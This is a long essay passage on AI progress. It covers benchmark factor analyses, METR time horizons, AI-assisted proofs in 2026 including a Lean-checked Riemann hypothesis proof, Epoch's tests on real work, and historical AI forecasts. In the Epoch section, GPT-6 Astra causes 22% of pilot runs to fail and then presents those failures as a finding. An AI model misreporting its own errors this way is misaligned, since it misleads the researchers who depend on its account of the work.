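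Real benchmarks are closer to the second case. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 language models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers about 100 models. One dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation and three explained about 97%, with the second and third reflecting reasoning and programming. Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors for their 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. These studies mostly used written tests, so they provide little evidence about physical skills. Mixing very weak and very strong models in a sample also makes abilities look more closely connected than they would among the best models alone.

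The bigger problem is that a common factor may reflect only the training budget. Rich countries tend to have more hospitals and more airports than poor ones because they can afford more of both. Similarly, a developer with a lot of money buys more compute and more examples of everything, so its models would score higher on every benchmark even if each ability developed separately. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, as this explanation predicts. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between the factor and model size, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the factor (0.49² = 0.24). But size is a crude measure of budget, because a developer can also spend heavily by training a small model for longer.

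Separating the two explanations requires training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model, with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. Its gains carried over to other kinds of task when it learned by reinforcement learning, but it often got worse at those tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions. So abilities are connected in a way that a shared budget can't explain, but whether a gain spreads depends on how the model acquired it.

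Among the best models, differences between fields are small but not trivial. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks that index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, four points above the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering is larger than its overall gain over Sol.

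### Time horizons in software and other fields

Test scores from different fields are hard to compare, because 20% on one test may be more impressive than 70% on another. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by how long they take people. METR times skilled people on each task, then has a model attempt each one several times. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

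Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. If it succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, the shape of the curve implies that it succeeds 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at 50% reliability but one hour at 80%. The hours measure how hard a task is, not the model's working time, which may be a few minutes.

In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour on software tasks, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Developers have released stronger models since. Timing experts on tasks that take them weeks is slow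 and expensive, so the method now works less well for the models people most want to measure.

METR also estimated horizons for other fields in July 2025. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons between about 50 minutes and more than three hours, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would be about two years behind the other fields.

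This pattern fits the optimistic reading better than the pessimistic one. If the pessimistic reading were right, we would expect horizons to stop growing in fields where engineers had no mechanism to copy. Computer use has continued to improve. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Driving was the exception in METR's comparison. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

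### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a particularly good test because nobody copied a brain circuit for proving theorems. AI's contribution was still modest in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. By late May 2025, mathematicians had given it 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert might have found any one of these results after a few months of work.

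A year later, AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises work from May on an agent that solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent proposed proof strategies and checked each step by computer. In the same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid of the right scale. The model proved that some arrangements do, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. It was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

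By July someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that move every point in a space according to polynomial formulas, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo it. Fable itself supplied the counterexample, a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but can't be undone. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted that people can verify it extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force.

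In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that only one of the seven had been solved before. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on a rival proof, based on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. They announced a stronger result in November.

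Alpöge overshadowed that announcement on the same day, November 20, by releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones, and that this gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula estimates 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than about 550.

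AI had approached the proof in stages. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved a weaker statement in October. Human experts worked through that proof in detail.

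*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, describes how he and Claude divided the final work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he identified the real setting that corresponded to it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example concerns an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in the 20th century for a related problem. The argument relies on differentiation, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. The ideas in the simplified version had led Alpöge and Claude to consider replacing that step with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of number-theoretic object into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to study primes up to X.

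### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that mathematicians have used Lean since its introduction in 2013 to avoid repeatedly rechecking proofs by hand.

The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. A separate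 check at the University of Waterloo found no errors in any of the 175,187 files (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Understanding the proof will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to prepare a 265-page guide, but its November 22 draft still depends on 13 intermediate statements that the guide doesn't prove. So mathematicians can be sure that the result is true before any of them can follow the whole argument. People don't yet fully understand even the machine's output in this case, whereas the pessimistic reading assumes that they have to understand a mechanism before a machine can have it.

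One could reasonably suspect that the Jacobian conjecture was a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI, and that nobody hears about the problems AI fails to solve. That suspicion is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

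The point that Alpöge is an expert who spent months guiding Claude is harder to dismiss, but other results needed far less help. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once (706 by Williams's count, 377 by Quanta Magazine's, which Torres cites), and Quanta reported that most came from a single prompt. The models also drew on a vast amount of human mathematics, and one number theorist said the Riemann argument used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But learning from existing work is very different from having an engineer build in a copied mechanism. Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

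### Puzzles, robots and freelance work

For a few months in 2026, a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 seemed to expose a clear gap in what models could do. Each puzzle is a small interactive game with no instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March, people could solve all of them, while the best models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

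The comparison overstates how much the models themselves improved. The software company MindStudio notes that Astra took the test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart had worked under less favourable conditions. The ARC Prize team cautioned that solving the games doesn't prove general intelligence, though they called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning. Even so, learning the rules of an unfamiliar game is close to what Mitchell and other pessimists thought deep learning couldn't do. The newsletter Latent Space described both the benchmark and the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, as completely saturated.

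Robots have improved more slowly than language models. In 2025, language models first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the winning team in the BEHAVIOR challenge, in which simulated robots attempt 50 household tasks, scored only 26%. Part of the reason is that language models can learn from the trillions of words people have written, but there is no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in loading a dishwasher. A physical robot also has to practise in real time, and it breaks things while practising. These explanations don't require an undiscovered brain mechanism, although Zador would say that animals get by with so little practice because of the innate wiring evolution has given them.

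Paid freelance work has been difficult for models too. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on real projects from freelance platforms. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. Many of the projects involve animation, architecture and product design, so the scores reflect visual and design work more than office work generally.

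The result is still striking because the projects are simpler than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Unlike a freelancer, who gets a brief and the necessary files, an employee often has to work out what the task should be. Even high scores on these benchmarks would therefore not show that AI could take over a whole occupation.

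### Epoch AI's test on its own work

To test models on something closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave them its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested whether AI could do his tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, in which six models attempted five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each task came with a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

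Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures it had caused as an important finding about the models. A human researcher who did that would create more work than they saved, because someone else would have to notice the mistake.

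Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design is the best evidence in the test about learning on the job. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style, but it still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. A new employee would be expected to learn the style from such examples and improve with each correction. The model could use the material it was given, but it would start the next assignment with no memory of this one unless someone supplied a record of it.

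*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

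Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them, so the result that no tested model passed any task understates what models can do. It had already dropped basic chart-making, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts most of the time. The best score also rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, though the scores may not be strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues suggest that giving a task to a model can bring little economic benefit until the model meets nearly every requirement, and then quite suddenly become worthwhile.

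These scores also show a weakness in the common factor. It can summarise models' benchmark results in one number and still be a poor guide to which model would be better to work with. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's benchmark index and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it, but the two were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

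Another test ranked them the other way round. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Which model seems most generally capable therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the testers choose.

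### Whether checkable answers explain the pattern

A third explanation is that progress is fastest where a program can check the answer, because developers can then use reinforcement learning without paying people to judge the results. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof, and a game ends in a win or a loss, so a model can practise these tasks millions of times. To judge a research plan or the clarity of a chart, developers need an expert's opinion, which is expensive and may be inconsistent.

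Much of the evidence suggests that AI does best on tasks where success is easy to check. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgement. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 came in games with built-in scoring. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he fears that this includes building better AI. Williams considers the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

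This explanation competes with the pessimistic reading, although both predict uneven progress. Neuroscientists can't describe the mechanisms people use to prove a theorem or to decide what to leave out of a chart. If success depended on copying those mechanisms, models should be bad at both tasks. But they are very good at proving theorems and mediocre at deciding what to leave out of a chart, and the obvious difference is that a computer can grade only the proofs.

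But checkable answers can't fully explain which tasks deep learning succeeds at. Language models learned to translate, summarise and make jokes from ordinary text, with no program to tell a good joke from a bad one. In a simulated kitchen, a computer can easily check whether a cup is on the shelf, yet robots still did badly. The number of examples available and how hard it is to practise evidently matter too. Mathematics also involves more than checking. Lean can confirm each step that Claude writes down, but it can't suggest how long a chain of theta lifts should be. Claude made that suggestion, and Alpöge describes it as one of dozens of contributions that left him in awe.

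The measurements are also biased toward tasks whose answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks use such tasks because progress on them takes less effort to measure. A model could become much better at advising a grieving client or running a meeting without any benchmark showing it. Epoch's results suggest that models are improving at open-ended work too, but those results took far more effort to produce than ordinary benchmark results do.

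Developers can go beyond the tasks that programs can check today. The experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests that some of what a model learns by trial and error in mathematics carries over to other work. Developers can also hire experts to write lists of requirements like Epoch's, and train a second model to grade attempts against them. The grader is the weak point of that plan. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model trained to satisfy such a grader would learn to repeat the grader's mistakes.

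## What AI researchers promised before deep learning, 1957 to 2011

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that past forecasts of human-level AI failed because researchers extrapolated from early successes. Those successes, like many of today's, came on tasks whose answers can be verified, such as playing checkers and proving theorems in logic. Most people know the forecasts from a few often-repeated quotations. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts and found that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of these quotations exaggerate it.

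### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

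*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes at length the evidence Simon offered. He admitted that computers had so far handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, are not well structured. But he thought heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer, would let computers handle these problems too. His best example was a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw that found proofs of theorems. Other programs could tell the letter O from the letter A, design small electric motors or play a fair game of checkers. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few".

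The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction took longer by any demanding standard, because AI began to settle well-known open problems largely unaided only in 2026. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon didn't specify which critics had to be satisfied. The psychology prediction was wrong. Richard Bellman, a prominent mathematician, objected at the time, calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's (1958) reply in the same journal.

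In his most famous forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the same passage describes people still working in 1980 in jobs where they kept a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He therefore doubts that Simon meant HLMI.

The context softens the forecast less than it seems to. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or repair two engines in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one engine. In the time it takes to repair an engine, the machine could write five reports and the person only one, so the person should repair the engines. People can keep a comparative advantage even if machines outperform them at everything, so Simon may have meant his sentence literally. The context does show that he expected modest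 changes to working life, with people "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day operations. But the forecast was badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

### The perceptron and the newspapers

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, on an ordinary IBM computer at a Navy press conference. The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in *The machine that learned too early*, 2026). Three months later Rosenblatt wrote in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1958) that the perceptron still existed "only in concept".

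The design randomly connected a grid of light sensors to a layer of units split into two groups. One group pushed the machine's answer towards 1 and the other towards 0, and the group with the stronger total signal won. The active units in the winning group then grew stronger. During training the experimenter forced the right answer, so that squares, for example, strengthened units in one group and circles strengthened units in the other. A new square would probably activate many of the units that earlier squares had strengthened.

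Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify about 92% of the shapes it had seen and 85% of new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would approach 88.7%, and a larger perceptron would do better. Simulations supported the main predictions. He also had a proof that a modified perceptron would sort what it saw into meaningful classes without a teacher.

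Rosenblatt concluded from this evidence that a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training would soon exist. He speculated about automatic pilots, spoken translation and a robot passenger on space flights. But his claims were considerably less extravagant than the newspaper's. He said nothing in these articles about walking or consciousness, and he told readers not to expect practical applications soon.

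In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons had severe limits. The standard example is that a single unit can't be made to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit fires when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units solves the problem, and backpropagation later gave researchers a practical way to train one.

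Funding for neural networks nevertheless shrank to almost nothing. The usual account is that the proofs showed researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that this account reflected the growing power of the rival symbolic approach, whose programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Rosenblatt had suggested that perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands. Their many-layered descendants now do both, so he was wrong more about the time and further discoveries required than about the kind of machine.

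### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

The British mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. His *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gave 1978 as the date and estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

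Good based his argument for this mostly on evolution. Programs could already play checkers and prove elementary theorems, but he thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Human form accounted for only about a million of the billions of years of evolution, so he expected the remaining steps to be mainly a matter of money. He thought a much more expensive machine would match a baby, and a little more spending would produce a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design its successor. He based the cost on the number of neurons in the cortex. He didn't explain how he arrived at the date, which he offered "for what it is worth".

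Good also wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, machines would still be extremely useful for finding information, and they would translate languages and write poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought the odds were against such a ceiling. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine smarter than any person to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his central estimate from eight years before.

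Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". His evidence was that machines could play games, learn to play them, do some abstract mathematics and handle sentences in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers could beat almost anyone at chess but could not hold a sensible conversation.

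A 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes shows how little Minsky thought was missing. He doubted that the IBM 704, given more memory, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was possible. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as that computer. Minsky was also willing to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, called these nice bets but asked, "Will I live so long?"

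A more extreme forecast often attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had thought at the time that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

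### The 1972 survey

The famous forecasters may not have spoken for their colleagues. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second, on most definitions, by 2022, but the largest group has not been shown to be too optimistic.

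The poll has weaknesses. It didn't ask people how confident they were, and *Michie Survey*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that Michie's article explains little about the method. It isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. AI Impacts also found no sign of an answer option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to choose one or the other. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* takes the median answer as 50 years, which is later than in most surveys since 2005, where the median was commonly 20 to 40 years. The researchers of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors, though by then some early promises had already failed.

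### Why the early methods stalled

Most early programs searched through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grew too fast. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences, and looking three moves ahead means considering 1.8 billion. Every further move by both sides multiplies the work by 1,225, so even a computer a thousand times faster cannot search one full move further in the same time. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion. Heuristics helped by ruling out unpromising moves, but someone had to specify which moves were unpromising, and nobody could do that for everyday problems.

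Demonstrations in simplified settings made AI look easier than it was. A programmer can list every relevant fact and possible action in a toy world of a few blocks on a table, but a kitchen has too many to list. Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively in 1974, but that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods did not work on larger problems.

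Programmers may also have misled themselves with the names they chose. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". Mitchell quotes his advice to call such a routine "G0034" instead and see whether it still seemed to understand anything.

Machine translation is a good example of the first-step fallacy, which is mistaking an easy start for real progress. By 1963 programs could translate well enough for a reader to get the general idea, but refining them would not have produced first-rate translation. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that would require at least a primitive grasp of meaning, which the programs didn't have. In 1966 an official American committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for the field.

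The fallacy is easier to identify in hindsight. Telling squares from circles also looked like a toy problem, and an observer in 1970 could reasonably have dismissed the perceptron for the same reasons as the translation programs. Yet the perceptron was a first step toward deep learning, although the rest took several discoveries and far more computing power.

### What the expert systems boom promised

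In the 1980s companies tried to avoid the search problem by building expert systems, programs that were given specialists' knowledge as rules. Some worked well. One, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 in development. Spending on AI rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

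The weakness was that people had to enter the knowledge by hand. As Mitchell explains, specialists can describe the rules of their job, but they also rely on a great deal of common sense without noticing it, so they never think to mention it to the programmer. Each new subject also required another round of interviews.

Histories often list this boom as a second failed promise of human-level AI. Muehlhauser disagrees, because most of the enthusiasm was for useful programs in narrow fields. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three were extrapolations of computer power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 Fortune article opened with talk of a breakthrough in machine intelligence but later warned of the first-step fallacy. McDermott,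 who remembered the previous boom, warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of this one.

The expert systems boom is better evidence that investors and sales staff overestimated a product than that researchers forecast HLMI too soon. A company that bought a disappointing expert system was not expecting a machine with human abilities. The evidence is mixed, though, because Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

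### What the critics got right

Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people do not solve problems the way the programs did. A chess player notices a promising part of the board before calculating anything, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Programs that followed explicit rules had to search through alternatives that people never consider.

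Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus was partly to blame, since he often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. The difference matters because neural networks also run on digital computers but learn to spot promising patterns without anyone writing the rules.

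*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. Dreyfus, a philosopher, made better forecasts than the organisers, although they understood computers far better. This doesn't mean that outsiders were generally reliable. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof ruled out machine intelligence, but he did not explain why it would prevent intelligence in machines and not in brains.

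James Lighthill, an expert on fluid mechanics, reviewed AI research for the British research council that funded it. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of the field's failure to meet expectations. The council published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments from others, including Michie. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was right about the methods he reviewed. But in making the cuts, the government also assumed that nothing better was likely to come soon, which is harder to establish. Britain restored the funding in the 1980s.

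Shannon's doubts bear most directly on the pessimistic reading. In 1963 he called attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells important in the long run, but he expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two without "a genuine break-through in our knowledge of neurophysiology". Simulated networks had a few thousand cells at most, and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He wrote that even with that many cells, nobody would know how to connect them.

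He was right about the next two decades. Neural networks eventually succeeded without the breakthrough he had in mind, because training produced the connections that neurophysiologists could not supply. Two years earlier he had come closer to what happened when he suggested that pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer in which no single component had a simple function of its own.

Shannon was not a consistent sceptic either. Muehlhauser credits him with reasonable expectations about the pace of progress, but Mitchell quotes him confidently forecasting in 1961 that within 10 or 15 years laboratories would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

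Muehlhauser thinks he might well have accepted the hype himself at the time if he had studied for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser was writing with hindsight, but Pierce had none in 1961 and still wasn't persuaded by two of the field's leading figures.

### A flawed study of 95 forecasts

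Forecasts of human-level AI became more common from the 1990s, and many relied on the growth of computer power. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That date has arrived, and AI is well ahead of most people in mathematics but still behind a competent employee in many kinds of office work. A 2011 forecast that AI would be replacing scientists and other professionals within a decade was clearly wrong.

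Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined whether such forecasts could be trusted. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were scattered, often more than 50 years apart. Forecasters most often expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after their prediction, as did 21 of 62 experts' predictions and 13 of 33 non-experts' predictions. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

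Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones. They found no support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", which described how the forecaster had reached a date. The label covered experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts, while experts who gave an argument were counted as amateurs. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala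 accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field.

| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to put it 10 to 25 years away, although both groups were small. They may have known more about the subject, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work.

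The comparison with failed forecasts has another flaw, which AI Impacts explains with an imaginary case. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of the nine forecasts have failed. Three of those six are ten-year forecasts and only one is for 30 years, even though people chose the three periods equally often. Failed forecasts are bound to be shorter on average because many of the long ones haven't had time to fail. If the failed forecasts match the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the recent forecasts must differ from the older ones.

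AI Impacts compared forecasts from different periods after removing duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 forecasts. Those made before and after 2000 looked much alike, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The early pioneers who published a date do seem to have been unusually optimistic.

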